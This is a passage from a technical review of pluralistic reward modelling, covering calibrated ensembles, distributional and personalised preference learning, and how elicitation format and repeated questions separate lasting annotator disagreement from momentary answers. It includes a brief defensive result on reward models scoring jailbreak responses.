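In practice, Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one reward model at a time. They train the first to predict the annotator fractions, whereas ordinary training often uses the majority's verdict. They then train the next model on the differences between those fractions and the ensemble's predictions. After adding it, they readjust each model's weight in the ensemble but leave the earlier models unchanged. They can stop at a fixed number of models or when validation error stops falling.

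Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the first model ranks A higher, it predicts 100% for A. The remaining error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so training pushes the second model towards B. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 then matches the split. During training, a smooth curve replaces the all-or-nothing vote so that the algorithm can calculate which small changes would help.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model, using four datasets with several judgments of each pair.

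| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Source of each vote | Average size of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | A person's overall preference, with ties excluded | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Scores from a reward model | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 on average | A person's helpfulness ratings | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 on average | A person's choice between two summaries | 84% |

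On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve by always voting with the majority. The gains tapered off around six models. The models also ranked responses differently from one another, though less so for the Reddit summaries.

The single function is a weak baseline, however. For a 60/40 split, it predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.16, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% exactly. The result shows that several fixed rankings represent disagreement better than one does, but not that an ensemble predicts splits better than the probabilities from an ordinary reward model. The advantage of the ensemble is that a developer can train a different chatbot on each function and let people choose between them.

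Small panels add to the measured error. With $n$ votes per pair, even a perfect ensemble has an average measured error of $p(1-p)/n$, which is 0.06 for a 60/40 split and four votes. Halpern and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the true error, but their correction accounts only for chance in which annotators took part, not for how the developer asked them.

As the table shows, a vote in the Reddit data is a choice between two summaries, while a vote in HelpSteer2 is a difference between two ratings. Each ensemble trains on one dataset, so it fits the vote fractions that one procedure produced. Its error can be low even if another procedure would have produced different fractions.

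Their view that preferences depend heavily on context shapes the design, but "context" in the formula means only the prompt. Because they don't record identities, an annotator can side with one reward function on medical questions and another on politics. The design therefore needs a stable fraction for each comparison, but doesn't need each person's preferences to be stable. Many different mixtures of people could produce the same fraction.

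### Fitting a range of scores to each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work with anonymous comparisons, but they fit a range of possible scores to each response. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted share preferring A to B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

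where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the range can have any shape. A wide range is a sign that hidden context affects how much people like the response.

If $u(a,z)$ is the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$, the comparison data show only an average over contexts:

$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\left[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\right],$$

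with ties counted as half. The theorem that standard training ranks responses by Borda count applies whatever $z$ stands for. A single annotator who ranked three responses A, B, C on 60% of occasions and B, C, A on 40% would produce the same data and the same scores as the sixty and forty annotators in the earlier example. Siththaranjan and colleagues explicitly count irrational and noisy decisions as hidden context.

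Borda count ignores how much each person cares. They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and costs the other 80% one point of annoyance. Its average value is

$$0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2,$$

so including it does more good than leaving it out. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it. With two options, Borda count is simply a majority vote, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

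Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every response, because standard training still ranks responses by their average value. An annotator who wavers evenly would add this kind of noise. The thirty annotators who switch in the medical example wouldn't, because rating the answers separately always moves them towards the detailed one.

The theorem also assumes that training can give any response any score. Real reward models can't do this, because they calculate scores from a fixed set of features or parameters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a result for reward models that are linear in such features. In these models, training can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, which could never happen under Borda count.

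### Detecting hidden context

To measure the overall influence of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. It was tested on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When each response's score was represented by an average and a standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

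The hidden context in this experiment was the annotators' instructions, so the method detected a change in elicitation. But $r^2$ could fall in the same way if all the annotators had the same instructions and half of them cared more about harm. A developer can therefore use a low $r^2$ to detect that some context is missing, but not to tell whether annotators held different values or were asked different questions.

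The range of scores has a practical use even if its cause is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Their reward model with evenly spaced scores rated the harmful response above the safe one in 32.1% of cases. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average, this fell to 13.4%, and the model was just as accurate about helpfulness. This method penalizes responses that do badly in some contexts, which is sensible when the contexts are helpfulness and harmlessness. But it could also penalize a response only because its score depends on the format.

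For the two medical answers, the version with averages and standard deviations learns very little from the pooled split. A 55% share means only that the average scores differ by 0.126 times the combined standard deviation, so a small difference with a small standard deviation fits as well as a large difference with a large one.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that part of this problem remains no matter how many pairs the developer collects. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. The $r^2$ statistic doesn't change either, because it is a ratio, but the width of each response's range doubles, so that width has no fixed meaning.

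They solve this by judging each response on its own against a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the lower one in 84% of judgments and the higher one in 50%. If the scores are normally distributed, the lower threshold is about one standard deviation below the average and the higher one is at the average, so the average and the standard deviation are both about 1. With these extra labels, Fang and colleagues improved on other methods across four datasets.

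But this assumes that comparisons and single judgments reflect the same underlying value. The thirty annotators who switch violate that assumption, because they favour the accurate answer when comparing two answers and the detailed one when judging each alone. Fitting the reward model to both kinds of label would produce a compromise that depends on how much weight the developer gave each. In the experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the threshold labels from other reward models or from scores that judges had given the responses, not from the people who made the comparisons.

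### Placing each annotator among a few types

A developer who keeps track of who gave each answer can fit a model to groups or individuals. The groups may be demographic, or an algorithm may form them from people's answers. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use a softer version of grouping. They place responses in a space where each annotator prefers whichever response is closer to their own ideal point. That point is a mixture of a few prototypes that everyone shares:

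$$a^{(i)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^{(i)}\,p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is a prototype and $w_k^{(i)}$ is the weight that annotator $i$ gives it. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Once training has fixed the prototypes, the developer can add a new person by fitting only that person's weights.

In the medical example, one prototype would favour accuracy and the other detail. The forty and the thirty who never switch would sit close to the prototypes. Each of the others has given one answer for accuracy and one for detail, so the model would place them halfway between and predict that they choose each answer half of the time. The overall share would again be

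$$0.40\times1+0.30\times0+0.30\times0.5=0.55.$$

Recording identities helps because the model no longer counts people who switch answers as supporters of either view. But it represents them as moderates who could give either answer, even though their answers are completely predictable from the format.

In a second version of *PAL*, each person's ideal point can depend on the prompt, so someone can want accuracy about medicine and detail about cooking. Each person's weights on the prototypes still stay the same across prompts. Neither version lets the ideal point depend on the instructions or the format.

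### Inferring a person's preferences from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, drop the prototypes and describe each annotator with a list of numbers, $z$. One part of the model, the encoder, estimates $z$ from several of the person's comparisons. Another part, the decoder, scores responses in the light of it:

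$$P(A\succ B\mid z)=\frac{e^{r(A,z)}}{e^{r(A,z)}+e^{r(B,z)}}.$$

Training rewards correct predictions of the person's choices and penalizes estimates of $z$ that are far from a standard starting distribution. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing people. After a new user makes a few comparisons, the encoder estimates their $z$ and the reward model adapts to them.

The method needs several comparisons from each person, and $z$ must stay the same across them. Poddar and colleagues write that they are concerned more with rational people who want different things than with inconsistency. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), which adapts the method to data that stay on users' devices, explicitly assumes that a single preference vector governs each user.

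In that successor's formula, as written, the user's vector adds a fixed amount to options A and B, whatever the two responses contain. Unless the order of the responses carries some meaning, the vector can represent a habit of picking the first or second option, but not a preference for accuracy or detail.

A more basic weakness of the original method is that the decoder can learn to ignore $z$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often produced the same estimate for everyone, which left an ordinary reward model with a single score. They attribute this to noisy feedback and to the decoder's ability to do fairly well from the response text alone.

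To fix this, they invent an opposite for each annotator by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. They then train the encoder to give the annotator and their opposite mirror-image estimates, so $z$ must contain information about the direction of someone's preferences. The table shows how often four kinds of reward model, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correctly predicted users' choices.

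| Reward model | Pets, two kinds of user | UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | UltraFeedback, four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The original method clearly beat Bradley-Terry only on the simple task about pets. The swap-guided version did better throughout, but the users were simulated. In the UltraFeedback tests, each simulated user always chose the response that GPT-4 had scored higher on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Their preferences therefore never changed, but the best model still predicted only 62% to 64% of their choices.

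An annotator whose choice changes with the format would be harder to represent. Suppose the record contains one choice of the accurate answer and one of the detailed answer, but not the formats. Reversing both choices produces the same record, so the estimated preference must stay the same when its sign is reversed. Only zero meets that condition, so the model would treat the annotator as having no particular preference.

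### Do real annotators need their own reward functions?

A newer family of methods builds each person's reward function from shared components. *LoRe* (2025) learns a few basic reward functions and gives each person a set of weights on them. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights from a handful of comparisons.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split those weights into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person:

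$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar{w}+\delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a numerical summary of the prompt and response, $V$ contains the basic reward functions, $\bar{w}$ contains the shared weights and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so a developer can measure what these deviations add.

On real data, the personal part of the model added nothing measurable. Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment, another dataset that records who made each judgment. For 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared part alone was about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model. For new users, personal weights fitted to five comparisons were about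 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues inserted two groups with opposite preferences into the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In a dataset of invented users, predictions from a person's own reward function were 40 points more accurate than predictions from someone else's. The researchers caution that real preferences may be weaker or may involve features that their summaries of the responses don't capture.

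They also found that a formatting error had inflated the published accuracy of *LoRe*. The released code stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could pick the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting this and a smaller error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, roughly the level of the reward model *LoRe* started from.

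This seems to conflict with PluriHarms, where adapting to individual annotators improved predictions of their harm ratings. But part of that improvement may come from learning who gives high scores to everything, a habit that doesn't affect which of two responses they score higher. Personalization can therefore improve predictions of ratings even if everyone ranks the responses the same way.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that personalization and pluralism are different goals. A system may predict one user's choices well without covering the range of views in a population, or match the population's split while serving a particular user badly.

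### Learning without names, and learning over time

Some developers can't record who gave each preference. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) look for the main ways in which preferred options differ from rejected ones in an anonymous crowd's answers. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and keep both ends of each direction because some people may like what others dislike. A new user then answers a few questions, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict those answers. They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on chatbots.

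Here the possible preferences are learned from the crowd, and a new user's answers to a few questions determine how to weight them, so the format of those questions matters a great deal. Someone whose preferences change with the format would seem to favor accuracy if the questions showed responses side by side, and detail if they showed them one at a time. The method also assumes that the preferences learned from the crowd are meaningful for the new user, and that the user will keep wanting what those first answers implied.

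*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) relaxes the assumption that preferences last indefinitely. It uses a method such as *LoRe* to fit a reward function to each annotator from data gathered at a starting date, treats these functions as potential jurors, and adapts the jury at a later stage. But each juror still begins as a single reward function fitted to all the answers an annotator gave at the start.

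### When each annotator uses only one format

So far, everyone in the medical example has answered in both formats. Suppose instead that the developer randomly assigns half of each group to comparisons and half to separate ratings. The overall split is still 55/45, but nobody contradicts themselves. Of the thirty who would have switched, fifteen choose the accurate answer every time and fifteen give the detailed answer the higher score every time.

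A personalised model would now represent 55 people as caring about accuracy and 45 as caring about detail, all perfectly consistent. It would predict well if the developer tested it on further answers from the same people in the same formats. Recording identities made it possible to tell which people switch, but only because each of them had answered in both formats.

Correcting for how people use rating scales wouldn't help. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a separate adjustment for each rater to account for differences in how they use the scale, such as harshness. Pooling unadjusted scores confuses harshness with quality. But shifting or stretching a person's scale doesn't change which answer they scored higher, so the thirty would still favour detail in ratings and accuracy in comparisons.

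Other methods do change the order. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports that comparisons and scores often conflict on the same items. It measures the share of pairs on which they conflict, which would be 30% in the medical example if everyone answered in both formats. It then edits the scores until none contradicts a comparison. Applied to the hundred annotators, this would turn a 55/45 split into 70/30, because it treats the comparison as correct and the score as noise.

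A developer who doesn't want to make that choice can record the format and give it to the reward model along with the prompt. A calibrated ensemble could then match both splits, 70/30 for side-by-side comparisons and 40/60 for separate ratings. But the developer would have to specify a format every time the model scored a chatbot's response.

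## Can the data separate lasting disagreement from momentary answers?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses and split 50/50. Every annotator may be wavering and would pick each response half the time. They may form two camps of fifty who would never change sides. Or none of them may have a preference, and they click at random because the screen requires an answer. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that ordinary annotation data can't distinguish these cases, however many annotators a developer adds. They also work out which extra answers would distinguish them.

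### Three quantities behind one split

In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers lasting values as well as habits and ways of reading the instructions. For a given pair of responses, annotator $i$ prefers A on some occasions, prefers B on others, and sometimes has no strict preference. Let $m_i$ be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, so it runs from −1 to 1, and let $a_i$ be the probability of having no strict preference. The model then describes the whole group with three numbers:

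$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m_i],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}(m_i),\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a_i].$$

The average direction, $\mu$, is A's share of the votes minus B's, so a 60/40 split gives 0.2. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, measures how much annotators' own leanings differ. The last number, $\alpha$, is the share of answers given without a strict preference, because the annotator finds the responses equal or impossible to compare, or would rather not answer.

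In most datasets, each anonymous annotator makes one forced choice. If people without a preference choose A with probability $1/2$, the share choosing A is $(1+\mu)/2$. This share doesn't depend on $\tau$ or $\alpha$, so the three groups look the same.

| Group | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 |
| Two fixed camps of equal size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50/50 |
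| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50/50 |

Saravanan and colleagues also prove exactly which combinations can produce a given split:

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

For a 60/40 split, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.8. Out of 100 people, twenty would then prefer A and eighty would guess, forty each way, so every vote for B would come from someone with no preference. At the other extreme, sixty people firmly prefer A and forty firmly prefer B, and $\tau$ is 0.96.

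A pairwise-calibrated ensemble would give B's supporters 40% of the weight in both cases. Saravanan and colleagues suggest different treatments: average out wavering answers, personalise for lasting camps, and ask further questions or abstain when many people have no preference. When two groups need different treatments but produce the same split, their anonymous forced choices are identical data, so any algorithm that uses only those choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups.

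### What a second answer and an abstain button reveal

Asking the same person twice makes it possible to calculate $\tau$. Someone with leaning $m_i$ chooses A with probability $(1+m_i)/2$ and B with probability $(1-m_i)/2$. If their two answers are independent, the probability that they differ is

$$2\times\frac{1+m_i}{2}\times\frac{1-m_i}{2}=\frac{1-m_i^2}{2}.$$

Averaging over everyone gives the rate of disagreement within people. For two different people drawn at random, the same reasoning uses the group's average leaning:

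$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[m_i^2]}{2},\qquad D_{\text{between}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_i^2]-\mu^2}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

With two fixed camps of equal size, different people disagree 50% of the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so $\tau$ is 1. If everyone wavers evenly between the two answers, people disagree with each other and with themselves 50% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0. Both rates are also 50% if everyone guesses, so repeating questions can't distinguish people who waver from people with no preference.

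An abstain button can separate waverers from people with no preference, because waverers would pick a response and people with no preference would press the button. The share of annotators who press it is $\alpha$. Committed people would pick a response too, so a developer also needs to repeat the questions to tell them from waverers. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would divide $\alpha$ between those two reasons for abstaining, and offering the buttons twice would show whether the same people abstain each time.

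These results depend on how people behave when they have no preference. In the earlier example without a tie button, twenty undecided people could move A's share anywhere between 50% and 70%. A developer who doesn't know how people guess can't recover even $\mu$ from forced choices. Guessing can also distort the repeats. If A is always on the left, people who click left out of habit will seem to have a lasting preference for A. Randomizing the positions each time solves this, because clicking left then selects A or B at random.

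Adding the button may also change how people answer. The model assumes that people press it only when they have no strict preference, but a tired annotator might press it to avoid a hard decision. The share who press it could then be larger than the share who were guessing before the developer added it.

It is hard to estimate $\tau$ precisely for a single pair. If 100 people each judge an evenly split pair twice and $\tau$ is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be off by 0.15. Datasets with four judgments per pair are far too small for this. But a developer can estimate the average $\tau$ for a dataset by averaging the two disagreement rates over many pairs. Repeating a random 5% of the items might be enough for that.

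### An estimate for the kidney decisions

In their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant about the same pair of patients up to 20 times, so their published figures allow a rough estimate of $\tau$. They do not report this estimate, which is calculated below. For one controversial pair, 63.2% of answers favoured the more popular patient. On average, participants made their own usual choice 85.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points across participants.

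The split gives $\mu=0.632-0.368=0.264$. Its square is 0.07, so $\tau$ can be at most 0.93. Someone who makes their usual choice a share $s$ of the time has a leaning of $2s-1$ towards one patient or the other, and squaring removes the direction. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[m_i^2]\approx(2\times0.858-1)^2+4\times0.141^2\approx0.59.$$

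This slightly overstates people's consistency, for the same reason that someone flipping a coin would look 59% stable. Correcting for 20 answers per person lowers the figure to 0.57, and

$$\tau\approx0.57-0.07=0.50.$$

By this estimate, two different participants would disagree about 46% of the time, and one participant asked twice would give different answers about 21% of the time. So slightly more than half of the disagreement between people was persistent. For the other two controversial pairs, the same calculation gives 0.59 out of a possible 1.00 and 0.45 out of a possible 0.81, both also a little over half.

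The estimate assumes that each person's leaning stayed the same for two weeks and that their answers were otherwise independent. If participants recognised a pair and repeated their earlier answer, the true $\tau$ is lower. The estimate also assumes about 20 answers from everyone, although some participants gave about half that many. With ten answers each, it would be 0.48. Having only 52 participants adds more uncertainty, 0.1 or more in either direction.

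Participants had no abstain option, so $\alpha$, the share of answers that were guesses, is unknown. Their consistency limits it, because a person who often guesses can't also be highly consistent. Under the model, $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0 to $1-\mathbb{E}[m_i^2]$, which is about 0.43.

### How many answers each person has to give

Even a developer who knows $\mu$ and $\tau$ may not know which response people value more on average. For example, two groups could both split 50/50.

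| Group | One fifth of people choose A | Four fifths of people choose A |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Second group | 10% of the time | 60% of the time |

In both groups, $\mu$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 0.16. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing A 90% of the time means a score gap of 2.20 in its favour, and choosing it 40% of the time means a gap of −0.41. The average gap in the first group is

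$$0.2\times2.20-0.8\times0.41\approx0.11,$$

so A has the higher average value. In the second group, the gap is the same size but favours B.

One answer from each person gives a 50/50 split in both groups. Two answers don't distinguish the groups either, since 29% of each group choose A twice and 29% choose B twice. With three answers, 19.7% of the first group choose A every time, compared with 17.3% of the second. The developer therefore needs at least three answers per person, and enough people to detect a difference of 2.4 percentage points.

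In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank AI models by their average value to users when each user may value them differently on each task. With $d$ answers per person, the data reveal the average choice probability, the average of its square, and so on up to its $d$th power. They show that for any $d$, some groups can't be distinguished using $d$ answers per person, because score gaps depend on more than any fixed number of these averages.

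The number of answers needed from each person grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. Halving $\Delta$ therefore adds a fixed number of answers per person. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

The most obvious method does much worse and can need a number of answers proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. It estimates each person's score gap, keeps the estimate within the possible range, and averages the results. If someone's true gap is at the top of the range, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the errors don't cancel out.

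One of their better methods collects a random number of answers, usually a small one, and gives extra weight to information from the rarer long runs. The average number of answers stays constant however small $\Delta$ becomes. In one set of simulations, it was between 1 and 2.24.

The case where each person answers only once is especially important because it is so common. Aiyer and Shao credit *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) with showing that one comparison per user can't always identify the option with the highest average value, even with unlimited users. A developer can still estimate the annotator fraction, which needs only one answer from each person. A pairwise-calibrated model can therefore match the 50/50 split in both imagined groups, but it can't distinguish the group that values A more from the one that values B more.

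Real platforms collect few answers from each user. Aiyer and Shao cite an early 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average. Users also write their own prompts, so few of those votes would repeat an earlier comparison. Asking the same question more often would violate the mathematical assumption that repeated answers are independent, because someone who sees the same two responses five times in a row will remember which one they chose.

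### Linking answers to different questions

A developer might not need to ask people the same question twice if it records which answers came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide users into types with different reward functions. They prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average reward, extending a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues to other models of choice. Standard estimation methods also can't use anonymous comparisons to recover how much the types differ, but they can recover this if each answer is linked to one other answer by the same person, even about a different prompt.

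Shirali and colleagues train a model on these linked answers to predict the probability that one person makes two particular choices. They then apply it to the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability that someone prefers response B both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they prefer B and then A. The sum $J_1+J_2$ is the overall share preferring B, so

$$J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$$

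is the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing B. This equals $\tau/4$ in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, because $m_i$ runs from −1 to 1 and a probability runs only from 0 to 1.

The method could use datasets such as PRISM, which record who gave each answer but contain few exact repeats. If the training data contain no repeats, though, the model has to extrapolate from other comparisons to predict how often people change their minds about an identical pair, and the estimate of $\tau$ will be wrong if it predicts this badly.

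Training isn't straightforward even when every type of user answers every comparison. Shirali and colleagues studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With more than three types of user, any such method that reliably finds the chatbot with the highest average reward must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree, which is the data pluralistic methods aim to preserve. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead.

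*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the values people place on responses follow a normal distribution, choices between pairs also can't show whether people who like one response tend to like another. Suppose people rank three responses as ABC, BAC, CAB or CBA, with a quarter of them choosing each order. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. But if people choose the best of all three, half pick C, compared with a third if all six orders were equally common.

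*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a related finding by Chidambaram and colleagues that choices between two options can mix up the preferences of different subgroups, and that separating those preferences requires richer answers.

### Answers that repeat in only one format

Repeated questions can also make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Of the hundred annotators in the medical example, forty always prefer the accurate answer, thirty always prefer the detailed one, and thirty switch from accurate to detailed when they rate the answers separately.

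If a developer shows them the answers side by side twice, they split 70/30 both times and nobody changes their mind. Two different people disagree 42% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0.84, the highest value possible for that split. If the developer instead asks for separate ratings twice, the split is 40/60 and $\tau$ is 0.96, again the highest possible. With repeats in either format, all of the disagreement would appear persistent, even though the format determines what thirty of the hundred people prefer.

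The developer can discover this by asking each person once in each format. Two different people answering in different formats disagree 54% of the time, while one person's answers in the two formats disagree 30% of the time. Doubling the 24-percentage-point gap gives 0.48, much lower than 0.84 or 0.96.

This doesn't contradict Saravanan and colleagues, who define $\tau$ as stable variation of any kind, including different readings of the task, and say that it doesn't show whether people hold different values. But $\tau$ then depends on how people are asked, so like the annotator fraction, it needs an index for the elicitation procedure, $\tau_e$.

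### Splitting disagreement into four parts

With that index, a researcher can write person $i$'s answer under procedure $e$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$Y_{iet}=\mu+a_i+b_e+c_{ie}+r_{iet}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for the accurate answer and −1 for the detailed one, and $\mu$ is now the average over all people and procedures. The person term, $a_i$, is a person's leaning across procedures. The procedure term, $b_e$, is a shift in the group's average. The person-by-procedure term, $c_{ie}$, is the difference between a person's response to a procedure and the group's. The residual, $r_{iet}$, is whatever changes when the same person answers again under the same procedure.

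In the medical example, the accurate answer wins 55% of all judgments, so $\mu$ is 0.10 and the total variance is 0.99. The variance divides as follows.

| Part | Variance | Source in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.69 | The groups' average answers are 1, −1 and 0 |
| Procedure | 0.09 | The average answer is 0.4 side by side and −0.2 in separate ratings |
| Person by procedure | 0.21 | Thirty people switch and seventy don't |
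| Residual | 0 | Nobody wavers within a format |

The earlier figure of 0.48 is the person part minus the person-by-procedure part, because every switch reduces the match between someone's answers in the two formats. These values apply only to these two formats, since some of the seventy who never switched might switch in a third.

The design of the study determines which parts a researcher can separate.

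| Design | What it can show | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each person, one format | The split in that format | All sources of disagreement |
| Repeated answers, one format | Wavering within that format | Person and person-by-procedure parts |
| Different people in each format | How the format shifts the split | Person, person-by-procedure and residual parts |
| Same people, once in each format | What persists across formats | Person-by-procedure and residual parts |
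| Same people, repeatedly in each format | All four parts | Nothing, if the model's assumptions hold |

Lemli and Landy's two-session study of medical programmes used the fourth design, so it couldn't separate the task's effect on individuals from wavering.

The full design takes more work than ordinary annotation because each person judges the same pair four times, once in each of two formats on each of two occasions. People may carry an answer over from one format to the next, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Researchers can reduce this carryover by leaving time between the tasks and varying their order. They can limit the extra work by using the full design on only a small sample of pairs.

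### A decomposition of real labels

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply a similar idea to real annotations. Their statistical framework separates item difficulty, an annotator's general tendencies, an annotator's interpretation of the particular item, and momentary lapses. They test it on VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators said whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told whose it was.

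Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators. When they counted labels that departed from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. That figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected as errors, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators therefore tended to stand by their own readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed.

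However, accepting an old label is weaker evidence than choosing it again. An annotator who finds two labels reasonable might accept both explanations two months later, but still choose a different label if asked to annotate the item again from scratch.

Chew and colleagues also estimated how much the acceptance of labels varied by judge (a variance of 1.16 on the log-odds scale), by item (0.94) and by pairing of judge and labeller (0.23). They treat the pairing variance as the clearest sign of shared interpretations, since it shows that some annotators consistently accept certain colleagues' reasoning more than others'.

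This evidence is suggestive but limited. With only four judges, any estimate of how much judges differ is imprecise, and the largest part mostly reflects how strict they are, which needn't mean they read the sentences differently. The 16 pairings also include the four in which people judged their own work, so some of the 0.23 could come from people tending to approve their own explanations. By the usual convention for this kind of model, which assigns 3.29 to unexplained variation, the pairings account for about 4% of the total variation.

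All four VariErr annotators followed the same procedure, and Chew and colleagues' framework has no term for that procedure. They leave the effects of task design and question order to future work. If the way the task presents a sentence changes how an annotator reads it, their model counts that effect as part of the annotator's stable interpretation.

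## How does the design of the question change how diverse people's values appear?

Changing a question's design can change people's average answer, how widely their answers spread, or both. Suppose four annotators rate how harmful a post is from 1 to 5, and all of them answer 3. If new instructions lead all four to answer 4, the average has changed but they still agree. If the instructions instead lead two to answer 1 and two to answer 5, the average is still 3, but their values now seem sharply opposed.

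With yes-or-no answers, a change in wording that shifts the average answer usually also changes how much people disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators says yes, two annotators chosen at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A wording that lowers the share from 90% to 60% therefore raises disagreement from 18% to 48%, even if it made everyone more inclined to say no. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble fitted to the new answers would give the minority view 40% of the weight instead of 10%.

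### A conversation before labelling

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether people label posts differently after talking about their own lives. They recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada, half of whom had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated. Each annotator rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender, from a set of 30, on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The researchers designed the posts so that people from different backgrounds would plausibly read them differently. One post reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

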